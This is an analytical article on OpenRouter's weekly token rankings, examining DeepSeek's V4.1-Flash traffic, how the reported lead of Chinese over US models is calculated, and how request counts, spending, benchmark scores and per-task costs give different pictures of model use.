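By 23 November, OpenRouter's headline price for the model had fallen to $0.006 per million tokens of new input, 96 percent below DeepSeek's off-peak price, and $0.50 per million tokens of output, 17 percent below. OpenRouter also listed a batch variant, for work that can wait, at $0.20 per million tokens of output, a third of DeepSeek's price. Batch variants have their own entries in the ranking, so the snapshot's total should not include this traffic.

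Someone therefore almost certainly paid for the snapshot's 33.6 trillion tokens in the October week, though not necessarily the people using the model. An app maker can pay OpenRouter and let people use its app for free, and that traffic looks the same in the ranking as any other.

### Whether a maker could inflate its own rank

The simplest way for a company to raise its rank is to make its model free, as MiniMax did. OpenRouter openly allows this. If MiniMax's free traffic that week resembled the 50-turn session, the company gave away tokens worth about $330,000 at its list prices.

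A company could also send requests to its own model. The cheapest way would be to use cached input, which OpenRouter's ranking appears to count in full. At DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.003 per million cached tokens, 33.6 trillion tokens would cost about $101,000. The company could reach that total in a week by sending the same million-token prompt 33.6 million times, or about 56 times a second, and asking for one-word answers. If the company ran the model itself, OpenRouter would presumably return most of the money, and computing would be the main expense.

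With a free variant, the company would pay nothing for tokens, but it would need many accounts. Under the limits in fremodel, an account with $10 of credit could send at most a billion tokens a day to a model with a million-token window. Matching V4.1-Flash-1017's token total for the October week would take about 4,800 such accounts, all sending the longest possible prompts.

OpenRouter sets rate limits on free access, and its agreement for anonymous previews forbids users to bypass them or to send an excessive number of requests. It can suspend anyone who does. In its published ranking rules, OpenRouter does not mention any check for traffic that a maker sends to its own model, or any limit on how much one customer can contribute to a model's total. It may run such checks without describing them.

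There appears to be no documented case of a company inflating its OpenRouter rank with its own traffic. By late November, DeepSeek would have had little reason to try this with the launch version of V4.1-Flash, because it was no longer among that version's 29 providers and would have had to pay other companies for every fake request. That argument is weaker for the 1017 snapshot, because DeepSeek was its only provider when the snapshot entered the ranking. OpenRouter could largely settle the question by publishing how many paying accounts use each model and what share of the model's tokens comes from the largest one.

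## How the Chinese lead is calculated

According to 宋, Chinese models processed 93.54 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 19 to 25 October and US models processed 22.47 trillion, a lead of 4.2 to 1. Chinese models were ahead for the 26th week in a row. Both totals cover only the nine most-used models. In the weeks just before and after, the lead was about 3 to 1 among the top twenty models and probably closer to 2 to 1 across the whole platform. A model counts as Chinese if a Chinese company made it, even when an American company runs it.

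### Nine models and 72 trillion other tokens

The Chinese total is the sum of six entries, namely the top five and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash in eighth place:

33.6 + 18 + 13.7 + 13.2 + 8.97 + 6.07 = 93.54

The US total comes from the other three places in OpenRouter's main chart.

The newspaper does not assign a country to the tokens under Others, which total about 72 trillion. That is 38 percent of the platform's tokens and more than three times the US total. Song mentions once that the country totals cover models "on the list", but then reports the 26-week lead without mentioning that limit.

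If all the tokens under Others had gone to US models, the US total would have been 94.5 trillion, less than a trillion more than the Chinese total. If they had all gone to Chinese models, the Chinese lead would have been 7.4 to 1.

Others cannot have been entirely non-Chinese, because it included Chinese models such as StepFun's Step 5 Preview. That model had ranked third the week before with 11.5 trillion tokens, according to National Business Daily, and then lost about 70 percent of its usage. Adding the remaining 3.5 trillion or so would bring the Chinese total to 97 trillion and leave at most 91 trillion for everyone else.

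DoNews adds up the top twenty models' tokens by country, which leaves far fewer tokens unassigned. Its *周Token消耗榜丨164万亿近期首次回落，DeepSeek宕机与上新同步上演* gives the figures for the week before. The top-nine totals for the week after come from 东方财富网's *环比大增690％，MiniMax模型冲进全球AI大模型周Token调用榜第八！小米MiMo-V2.6-Flash跌出榜单* (2026), a reprint from National Business Daily. The last column below gives the lowest and highest possible Chinese share of all tokens on OpenRouter. Token counts are in trillions.

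| Week | Models counted | Chinese | US | Unassigned | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 October | Top 20 | 95.95 | 31.86 | 36.2 | 59–81% |
| 19–25 October | Top 9 | 93.54 | 22.47 | 72.0 | 50–88% |
| 26 October–1 November | Top 9 | 99.55 | 20.68 | 73.8 | 51–89% |
| 26 October–1 November | Top 20 | 116.50 | 38.54 | 39.0 | 60–80% |

In the week to 1 November, Chinese models would still have led by 1.5 to 1 if every model below twentieth place had been American.

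The difference between the two counts for that week shows that Chinese models in places 10 to 20 processed 17 trillion tokens and US models 17.9 trillion, so the Chinese lead came entirely from the top nine. The Chinese share of places 10 to 20 was 54 percent in the week of 12 to 18 October and 29 percent in the week of 2 to 8 November.

This estimate assumes that tokens for models below twentieth place, grouped as Others, were split between Chinese and other models in roughly the same proportions as tokens for the models ranked just above them. On that assumption, Chinese models processed between 61 and 70 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 19 to 25 October, or 1.6 to 2.4 tokens for every one processed by another country's model. OpenRouter's daily dataset of the 50 most-used models could narrow the range.

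### Why the ratio jumps from week to week

The published lead has varied between about 2 to 1 and 14 to 1 since May. The table shows token totals in trillions for the top nine. It also shows the ratio for the top twenty where DoNews has counted them.

| Week | Chinese, top 9 | US, top 9 | Ratio, top 9 | Ratio, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–10 May | – | – | 2.1 | – |
| 20–26 July | 33.0 | 2.3 | 14.1 | – |
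| 27 July–2 August | 28.1 | 4.4 | 6.4 | – |
| 3–9 August | 34.3 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 | – |
| 14–20 September | 67.5 | 14.2 | 4.7 | – |
| 21–27 September | 62.2 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 12–18 October | 79.2 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 19–25 October | 93.5 | 22.5 | 4.2 | – |
| 26 October–1 November | 99.6 | 20.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 2–8 November | 116.2 | 14.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |

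Most of the top-nine totals come from National Business Daily. Those for early August and early September come from 华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The totals for 20 to 26 July and 5 to 11 October are calculated from the percentage changes reported a week later. The top-twenty ratios for August and early October use figures from DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* and 张's *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四* (2026).

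The July ratio of 14.1 to 1 compares eight Chinese models with a single American one. Anthropic's Claude models had dropped out of the top nine, so the newspaper's US total included only one model, with 2.3 trillion tokens. Two weeks later, the US total had risen to 9.2 trillion, helped by OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna in fifth place. The ratio had fallen to 3.7 to 1, even though the Chinese total was 4 percent higher than in July.

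A smaller change in the ranking had a similar effect in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered in ninth place with 4.37 trillion tokens, which left only two US models in the top nine. The US total in 宋's count fell by 32 percent that week. It fell by only 9 percent in the top twenty, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜*. The US models that moved just below ninth place still had most of their users, but the newspaper no longer counted them.

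The Chinese share of all tokens is much steadier. Chinese models in the top twenty processed 57 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 9 August, 60 percent in the week to 1 November and 62 percent in the week to 15 November, based on DoNews' totals. These are minimum shares because they leave out every Chinese model below twentieth place.

A change in the number of models counted can also look like growth. For the week of 16 to 22 November, Yicai Global put the Chinese total at 111.16 trillion tokens, counting only the top nine models. A week later, 刘 gave 114.86 trillion for the same week, because Yicai had switched to the top ten and the tenth model was Chinese. The US total stayed at 19.21 trillion.

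Much of the lead also depends on one family of models, the V4.1-Flash line. Without it, the Chinese total for 19 to 25 October would be 41.9 trillion tokens and the lead would be 1.9 to 1. The line takes up two of the nine places. Merging its two entries would make room for the tenth model, which had at most 6 trillion tokens. The lead would then be between 3.3 to 1 and 4.4 to 1, depending on that model's country.

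### From a few percent to 32 weeks in the lead

a16z found that open-weight Chinese models rose from as little as 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13 percent over the year to November 2025, slightly less than open-weight models from the rest of the world. Closed-weight models from outside China still had 70 percent.

*Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the Chinese share at about 2 percent in mid-2025 and more than half in 2026. The 2026 figure is consistent with the minimum shares above. The 2025 figure seems low compared with a16z's yearly average, which a16z calculated from OpenRouter's own request records.

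The newspaper's method would have missed most of this early growth. In the week to 24 November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, and in the week of 1 December no Chinese model was. A country total based on the top nine would have shown zero Chinese tokens for that second week, although several Chinese companies had substantial traffic further down the ranking.

The Chinese total first passed the US total in February 2026, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. MiniMax M2.5 led the ranking at the time with about 1.7 trillion tokens a week. The lead didn't last, and the newspaper counted the next run of Chinese-led weeks from 2 March. *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (宋, 2026) gave 4.69 trillion Chinese tokens and 3.29 trillion US tokens for the second week of that run.

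In the fifth week of the Chinese lead, 30 March to 5 April, Chinese models processed 12.96 trillion tokens and US models 3.03 trillion, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens that week, so about 11 trillion were in neither total. If US models had processed all of those, they would have been ahead.

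That lead of more than 4 to 1 disappeared within three weeks. By the newspaper's count, the week ending 25 October was the 26th consecutive week in which Chinese models led. The run must therefore have begun in the week of 27 April to 3 May, so Chinese models cannot have led in the week of 20 to 26 April.

刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* that Chinese models had led for 32 consecutive weeks by 6 December. In the latest week, the seven Chinese models in the top ten processed 135.43 trillion tokens and the three US models 21.26 trillion, out of 235 trillion. This gave the Chinese models a lead of 6.4 to 1, down from 9.1 to 1 the week before. V4.1-Flash-1017 had dropped from 100 trillion tokens to 85.9 trillion, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had grown by 40 percent to 9.21 trillion.

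Chinese models in the top ten accounted for 58 percent of all tokens that week, so Chinese models led regardless of where the remaining models came from. Without the two V4.1-Flash versions, the lead would have been about 1.7 to 1. The largest US makers were slightly ahead of the largest Chinese ones in number of requests.

The evidence for the run is weaker in some earlier weeks. From 7 to 13 September, for example, the Chinese models in the top nine had 48 percent of all tokens, which is not enough to prove a lead over all other models combined. Chinese models as a whole very probably did lead, since some of the models under Others were also Chinese.

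### What makes a model Chinese

a16z's study classifies models by where their makers mainly develop them, and its Chinese group includes companies in Taiwan and Hong Kong. National Business Daily does not explain its rule, but its totals match the makers' home countries. Neither method considers where the model runs or where its users live.

Most models in the ranking are easy to assign to a country, but some are not. In August, DoNews counted a model from a company based in both the United States and France as American. Models built from another company's open weights are harder to assign. TNG, a German company, makes models by combining versions of DeepSeek's, and a16z recorded 1.13 trillion tokens for it in the year to November 2025. Those tokens are German by place of development, although most of the models' training took place in China.

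Anonymous models don't count toward any country's total until someone claims them. MiniMax's Space Bunny Alpha ranked third in the week of 21 to 27 September with 13.9 trillion tokens. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026) listed it separately from both countries, even though developers had already traced it to MiniMax.

National Business Daily must have left Space Bunny out of the Chinese total too. 宋 gave that total as 62.22 trillion tokens for the top nine, while DoNews counted 71.87 trillion for ten Chinese models without Space Bunny. If the 62.22 trillion had included Space Bunny, Chinese models below ninth place would have needed to account for 23.6 trillion. At most seven Chinese models ranked there, each with no more than 2.86 trillion, so together they could have accounted for only about 20 trillion.

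With Space Bunny included, the Chinese total would have been 76.1 trillion, and the newspaper would have reported a 13 percent rise for the week instead of an 8 percent fall.

MiniMax claimed the model just in time for the week of the 801 percent rise, so the free variant's 13.7 trillion tokens were counted in the Chinese total. Few of these tokens had moved from the anonymous entry, Space Bunny, which had fallen to 4.20 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October and dropped out of the top twenty the week after. Space Bunny averaged about 2 trillion tokens a day over the preview, but usage collapsed in October and recovered only when MiniMax relaunched the model under its own name.

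### Who runs the model and who gets paid

A Chinese model on OpenRouter often runs on American servers. In mid-July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the top five models were all Chinese with open weights. In late November, OpenRouter listed 29 providers for the launch version of V4.1-Flash. Most were American, including Google, CoreWeave, Together and Fireworks. At least four were Chinese: Alibaba, Baidu, SiliconFlow and StreamLake, which belongs to the video company Kuaishou.

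National Business Daily counts every token from the launch version as Chinese, even when another company runs the model. For example, if a developer in Texas sends a prompt to the launch version and OpenRouter passes it to Together, Together's servers generate the answer and return it through OpenRouter. DeepSeek never receives the text, because the weights it trained are a file on Together's machines and don't send data back to DeepSeek.

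Sacra estimates that OpenRouter keeps roughly 5 percent of what customers spend. If customers spent $100 on requests that OpenRouter sent to Together, about $5 would go to OpenRouter and $95 to Together. DeepSeek would get nothing, because it published the 1017 snapshot's weights under the MIT licence, which lets others use them commercially without paying.

If DeepSeek runs the model itself, as it did with the snapshot on release day, it receives both the prompt and the payment. Developers who don't want to send text to a company in China can exclude DeepSeek or choose a particular provider. As of November, OpenRouter's regional routing did not support the launch version of V4.1-Flash, so developers could not use it to keep requests within the European Union.

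It is only partly clear how V4.1-Flash's traffic divides between DeepSeek and other providers. DeepSeek was not among the launch version's providers on 23 November. If it was also absent throughout the week to 22 November, other companies processed all of that version's 15.4 trillion tokens that week, or 19 percent of the total for all V4.1-Flash versions. DeepSeek would then have processed at most the remaining 81 percent.

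DeepSeek's actual share of the snapshot's traffic was probably lower, because another provider was most likely offering the snapshot for less by then. OpenRouter chooses a provider by price and speed by default, but developers can set it to use the cheapest or the fastest instead. DeepSeek probably had a larger share in the week of 19 to 25 October, because it had been the only provider a few days earlier. But it had published the weights on the release day, so competitors could have started offering the snapshot at any time.

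Having several providers also makes a model less dependent on its maker's servers. On 15 October, DeepSeek's own service for V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro was down for nearly five hours, according to DoNews. Over one day in late November, OpenRouter got an answer from the launch version for 99.85 percent of requests. It estimated that the figure would have been 98.29 percent without switching between providers.

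## Why requests, spending and test scores give other rankings

DeepSeek received more requests than any other company on OpenRouter in the week of 19 to 25 October, but Chinese and American companies as groups received almost the same number. American models probably brought in more revenue, because the leading ones cost much more per token. In independent tests, V4.1-Flash-1017 scored far below the best American models. V4.1-Flash does better on cost per task. Its launch version cost about a quarter as much per task as an American model with a similar score.

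### Requests by company

OpenRouter gives these shares of text requests for the week:

| Company | Country | Share of requests | Change in its requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 26.5% | +16% |
| Google (probably) | US | 20.1% | +9% |
| OpenAI | US | 18.5% | +7% |
| Z.ai | China | 10.7% | −6% |
| Anthropic | US | 5.5% | +25% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 4.7% | −6% |
| Mistral AI | France | 2.0% | +4% |
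| MiniMax | China | 2.0% | – |
| Tencent | China | 1.8% | – |
| All others | – | 8.3% | +4% |

The five Chinese companies received 45.7 percent of requests and the three American ones 44.1 percent, a ratio of 1.04 to 1. By tokens, the Chinese lead among the nine most-used models was 4.2 to 1. The request figures are also more complete, since only 8.3 percent of requests are not assigned to a country, compared with 38 percent of tokens.

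The near tie depends on Google holding second place, which is likely but unconfirmed. Without Google, the American share would be 24 percent, plus the share of any American companies among the others. Google seems too big to be one of the others, each of which presumably had less than Tencent's 1.8 percent. One old Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, received about 2 percent of all requests in OpenRouter's 10,000-token length class, and Google has many newer models.

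The other candidate is a company called Typesafe. Two of its models received 862 million requests in the same length class, about 19 percent of the total and slightly more than the four DeepSeek models listed there. Typesafe also seems too big to be among the others, unless OpenRouter leaves its models out of the company shares. In early December, according to 刘, the largest US makers were slightly ahead of the largest Chinese ones in requests. This supports Google as the candidate, because the US lead would be hard to explain if Google had only a tiny share.

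Rankings by requests and by tokens differ so much because some companies' models receive much longer requests. MiniMax had 2 percent of requests, but its free M3.1 Flash alone had 7 percent of tokens, so MiniMax's average request was at least three and a half times as long as the platform average. Tencent's requests were at least two and a half times as long as average. If Google was second, it had a fifth of all requests but no model in the top ten by tokens.

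Among DeepSeek's own models, V4-Flash-0423 received more requests in the 10,000-token class (225 million) than V4.1-Flash-1017 (215 million). Even at 10,000 tokens each, those 215 million requests would have supplied only 2.15 trillion of the snapshot's 33.6 trillion tokens. Nearly all the rest must have come from longer requests, as one would expect from agents with long histories.

Requests to DeepSeek models grew by 16 percent that week, while token use across the V4.1-Flash line grew by 41 percent. Some of the new traffic probably replaced requests to older DeepSeek models, and the average request probably got longer.

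Request counts are also biased, toward work that is split into many calls. An agent might make 50 requests to fix one bug, and a program that sorts a million customer emails makes a million, each perhaps a few hundred tokens long. Neither the request count nor the token count measures how many people use a model or how much work it finishes.

### Who gets the money

OpenRouter also ranks the leading models for each kind of task by share of spending. At the end of October, Yicai Global reported that models from outside China clearly led these lists. General-purpose tasks accounted for 32 percent of spending, agent workflows for 31 percent and code for 27 percent.

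The most detailed figures are for classification, a general-purpose task in which a model sorts requests or documents into categories, for example to decide which department should answer a customer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 10.3 percent of spending, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4.1-Flash was the only Chinese model on the list.

V4.1-Flash needs many more tokens than an expensive rival to reach the same share of spending, so its place on the list implies that developers use it heavily for classification. But most of its traffic seems to come from agents, and Yicai Global does not give models' shares for agent workflows or code, where DeepSeek may do better or worse.

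OpenRouter publishes these figures only as shares, so the snapshot's bill for the week has to be calculated from token counts and prices. The table uses DeepSeek's off-peak list prices, and its first two rows assume that all traffic resembled the 50-turn agent session.

| Assumption | Average price per million tokens | Bill for 33.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every repeated token comes from the cache | 1.2 cents | $0.41 million |
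| 90 percent of input comes from the cache | 2.2 cents | $0.74 million |
| All tokens are new input | 15 cents | $5.0 million |

The second row is probably closest, because the launch version's providers had an average cache-hit rate of about 90 percent. The bill also depends on the share of output. If the model had produced one output token for every 15 input tokens, the average on OpenRouter in late 2025, the bill with 90 percent caching would have been about $1.8 million, more than two thirds of it for output. Peak prices would add roughly a fifth to any of these estimates if traffic was even throughout the week.

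In the seven days to 26 October, the snapshot processed 35.4 trillion tokens, 4.3 times the 8.23 trillion that Claude Opus 5.5 processed. If both had the same mix of cached input, new input and output, Opus 5.5 would bring in more money than the snapshot at any average price above 9.4 cents per million tokens.

That is a low price for a leading American model. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at $2 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $6 for output, so the same mix would cost 51 cents per million tokens. At that rate, Opus 5.5's tokens would have cost about $4.2 million, compared with less than $0.8 million for the snapshot's. DeepSeek's model would rank higher by spending only if Opus 5.5 cost less than a fifth as much as Grok 4.5, which is very unlikely for one of Anthropic's strongest models.

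In November, Yicai Global wrote that the Chinese companies still had trouble turning their lead in traffic into revenue. Open weights are part of the reason, since DeepSeek earns nothing when another provider runs its model.

### What DeepSeek's own tests show

DeepSeek published results for both versions of V4.1-Flash on ten tests, and the snapshot scored higher on all of them. These are some of the results:

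| Test | Kind of task | Launch version | V4.1-Flash-1017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions from many disciplines | 36.8 | 42.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 31.2 | 42.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| ProgramBench | Programming | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| Automation-Bench | Work across several business apps | 54.8 | 60.5 |
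| Chartography, with tools | Understanding charts | 78.9 | 83.0 |

The snapshot is plausibly better, since the scores rose in reasoning, programming and visual tasks. The size of the improvement is less certain, because DeepSeek chose and ran the tests itself and the two Terminal-Bench results come from different agent programs.

### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several tests into a single score. Version 5 came out on 27 October, two days after the week of the 801 percent rise ended. V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 32, according to DoNews, while Claude Opus 5.5 and models from OpenAI's GPT-6 series took the first five places. DoNews puts the gap between the best closed model and the best open one at 26 points. V4.1-Flash-1017 has open weights, so the best open model scored at least 32 and the best closed model at least 58.

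Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the index into four equal parts:

| Part | What the models do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Prepare documents for long business projects, automate work in business apps and answer questions about long PDFs |
| Coding | Change open-source software and complete tasks on a command line |
| Science | Do scientific work on a command line and solve hard physics problems |
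| General | Answer factual questions without making things up, and answer expert questions from many fields |

The coding part of the index includes FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. A change that fails any essential check gets no points. About 60 percent of the index's tests now use private questions or hidden answers, so companies have fewer chances to train their models on them.

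The launch version scored 40 on version 4.3 of the index, and the snapshot scored 32 on version 5. Version 5 has different and generally harder tests, so the lower score does not mean that the update made the model worse. DoNews also reports that the gap between open and closed models was once as small as 3 points on the old index. The new tests could account for much of the increase to 26 points.

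The results on version 4.3 give some idea of the launch version's strengths. It scored 40 overall and Grok 4.5 scored 39, but they did well on different tests. DeepSeek's model scored 69 percent to Grok's 58 on automating business apps, and 27 percent to 11 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Grok scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, 43 percent to 39, and much higher on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers. Grok scored 25 on that test and DeepSeek's model scored −5, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

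This mix is useful for an agent that can look things up and check its work by running a program, but less useful for someone who asks a factual question and can't check the answer. In version 5 of the index, automating business apps counts for only 5 percent of the total and AA-Omniscience for 15 percent.

The same test can give very different results depending on who runs it. These are the launch version's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenRouter lists the last two. The other independent tester, Vals AI, focuses on professional work such as law, finance and programming.

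| Tester | Reasoning setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | not stated | 31.2% |
| Artificial Analysis | maximum | 27% |
| Vals AI | high | 19.7% |
| Artificial Analysis | off | 5.6% |

The test has only 66 tasks, so the difference between DeepSeek's result and Artificial Analysis' best one is about three tasks. The difference between full-effort reasoning and none is far larger. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money gets a much weaker model under the same name, and OpenRouter counts both kinds of use in the same total.

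Vals AI (2026) tested the launch version on 10 September. The model scored 57.86 percent on the Vals Index, the company's combined score, and came 15th of 56 models. It ranked first among models with open weights, narrowly ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. OpenRouter's page showed 51.3 percent in November, probably because Vals AI had since changed the index.

The model's scores varied widely in Vals AI's separate tests. It scored 83.3 percent on LegalBench and 65.4 percent on a test of financial agents, but only 26.6 percent on a test of tax work. On ProgramBench, Vals AI measured 0.5 percent, while DeepSeek had reported 20.3 percent. A gap that large suggests that the two score the test differently. For example, one may give credit for partly working programs.

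The models with the highest scores can be entirely different from those with the most tokens. In mid-September, none of the ten highest-scoring models on OpenRouter's copy of the Intelligence Index was in the top ten by tokens. These ten included a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, which shared first place on the index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, at least one model, Claude Opus 5.5, was in both top tens, ranking seventh by tokens.

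### Long outputs and the cost of a task

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it needs many more tokens than other models. 宋 made this point in September about the launch version, which produced long outputs in Artificial Analysis' tests.

At peak prices, the 62,000 output tokens that V4-Flash-0731 used per task cost 8.2 cents, and the 89,000 that the launch version used cost 10.7 cents. Output for a typical test task therefore cost about 30 percent more, although DeepSeek had cut the price per output token by 9 percent.

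In long agent sessions, V4.1-Flash's lower input prices outweigh the cost of its longer replies. If it wrote 44 percent more on every turn of the 50-turn session, the off-peak cost would rise from 4.3 to 5.2 cents, still less than the 6.6 cents its predecessor would cost with shorter replies.

Artificial Analysis' comparison with Grok 4.5 shows the effect of long outputs between models from different companies. It uses DeepSeek's peak prices and scores both models on version 4.3 of the index.

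| | V4.1-Flash, launch version | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 40 | 39 |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.18 | $1.21 |
| Output tokens per task | 89,000 | 27,000 |
| Reasoning tokens per task | 63,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.27 | $1.04 |
| Time per task | 6.9 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

DeepSeek's model was 6.6 times cheaper than Grok per token but only 3.9 times cheaper per task. It wrote 89,000 output tokens to Grok's 27,000, and most of the extra was reasoning. The difference in output cost was therefore much smaller, at 11 cents for DeepSeek and 16 cents for Grok. Off-peak, DeepSeek's total cost per task would fall by half, to about 14 cents. The launch version finished sooner than Grok despite writing more than three times as much, because it wrote almost four times as fast.

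These are costs per attempt, and developers also pay for attempts that fail. If each attempt costs 27 cents and 40 percent succeed, a completed task costs about 68 cents on average. With a rival model that succeeds 80 percent of the time, attempts could cost 54 cents each and a completed task would cost the same. These success rates are hypothetical, and an index score of 40 does not mean that a model completes 40 percent of its tasks. V4.1-Flash and Grok had nearly equal scores, so failures probably change little in that comparison. Failures could matter a great deal in a comparison with a much stronger model such as Claude Opus 5.5, especially if a person has to find the mistakes.

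Costs from different versions of an index are as hard to compare as scores. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists the predecessor's cost as $0.06 per test, while the launch version cost $0.303. The predecessor also scored higher there, at 63.95 percent, even though Vals AI called the launch version the new best open model. The two models must have taken different tests, so the fivefold rise in cost shows very little.

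If the 1017 snapshot writes shorter outputs, as DeepSeek says, its tasks should cost somewhat less than the launch version's.

### Good value or just a low price

Several results support the view that developers use V4.1-Flash heavily because it is good value. The launch version matched Grok 4.5's score at about a quarter of the cost per task, and Vals AI ranked it as the best open model. The Flash models were already known for good value before V4.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4-Flash-0731 a score of 50 in July, one point less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and found it cost about 60 percent less per task. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, thought it might be the best value of any model at the time.

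A low price alone would not explain DeepSeek's lead, because cheaper models were available. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was free but processed less than a sixth as many tokens as the DeepSeek snapshot in the seven days to 26 October. Limits on free use must account for some of that difference, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash, also free, had the same kind of limits and processed more than twice as many tokens as Nemotron. Developers evidently care about more than price, and switching models on OpenRouter takes them very little work.

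The token count overstates the amount of work, because most of the tokens are cheap repeated input. An expensive model could do work worth more to its customers and still rank far lower by tokens. Spending rankings suggest this happens, at least in classification.

Test scores also give developers a reason to use stronger models for difficult work. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Claude Opus 5* gave the older Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 and V4-Flash-0731 a score of 52, both at maximum effort. Opus 5 cost at least $0.43 per task, even at low effort, while DeepSeek's model cost $0.11. A company might sensibly pay for Opus 5 on a few hard tasks and send thousands of routine ones to DeepSeek. DoNews similarly describes usage as a reflection of value for money and suitability for a job, and test scores as a reflection of the most a model can do.

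An American model can also top the ranking if it is cheap enough, as GPT-5.6 Luna did after OpenAI cut its price by 80 percent on 31 July. In the seven days to 15 September, Luna was first on OpenRouter with 17.4 trillion tokens, compared with 11.5 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731. But Luna also had a slightly higher test score than DeepSeek's model, so either price or performance could explain its success.

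DeepSeek's price rise in August is a more direct test of how much price matters. Willison listed V4-Flash-0731 in July at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. From 16 August, DeepSeek charged $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak, and twice as much at peak hours. The model's weekly traffic still rose 30 percent, from 8.83 trillion tokens in the week of 3 to 9 August to 11.5 trillion in mid-September. But OpenRouter's total traffic more than doubled between the end of July and mid-September, so the model probably lost share. Other providers could also run the same weights for less, which let some developers avoid DeepSeek's increase.

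## How much of the world's AI use OpenRouter sees

In the week of 19 to 25 October, OpenRouter processed 188 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion a day. That is at most about 8 percent of the tokens AI models process worldwide, and perhaps less than 4 percent. Google's API alone handled about 46 trillion a day around the same time. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most are developers who can easily change models, so their new favourites rise quickly in the ranking, but it misses some of the most heavily used models in the world.

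### Traffic that bypasses OpenRouter

According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's data leave out model makers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, consumer apps and web products. Requests that users keep private are missing too. These gaps don't all bias the data toward the same models.

A company that has settled on one model can buy it directly from the maker and avoid OpenRouter's fee. OpenAI disclosed in April that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, according to 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. That is about 22 trillion a day, compared with 3.2 trillion a day for the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine combined in the October week.

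Chinese models, too, can get far more use directly than through OpenRouter. By MiniMax's own count, M3.1 Flash processed several times as many tokens in its first three days as OpenRouter recorded for it in a week. So it isn't clear that leaving out direct sales favours Chinese models as a group. The omission mainly understates the use of models from companies whose customers don't need an intermediary.

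OpenRouter's figures leave out models that large companies use through cloud platforms where they already rent servers, such as Amazon's AWS. This probably hides a lot of business use of American models, and it also distorts the ranking of Chinese companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had no model in OpenRouter's top nine in the October week. Yet its cloud business, Volcano Engine, processed 49.5 percent of all model tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, according to *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. More than 200 companies each use over a trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine.

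Of the AI use missing from OpenRouter's data, chat apps involve the most people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google's Gemini app has reached a billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But chats are short. If each of OpenAI's weekly users sent ten messages of 1,000 tokens, including the chat history, they would use 12 trillion tokens a week, about a third of what V4.1-Flash-1017 processed on OpenRouter. Even a complete token count would therefore give little weight to chat apps, although they are how most people use AI.

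The last gap is the use of models on private machines. Leaving it out raises closed American models' share of the use OpenRouter sees, because only open-weight models can run on those machines. a16z notes that the models people most commonly run themselves are small. V4.1-Flash needs several data-centre chips, so private use probably adds less to its total than to the totals of small open models.

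### Daily totals from companies and Chinese institutes

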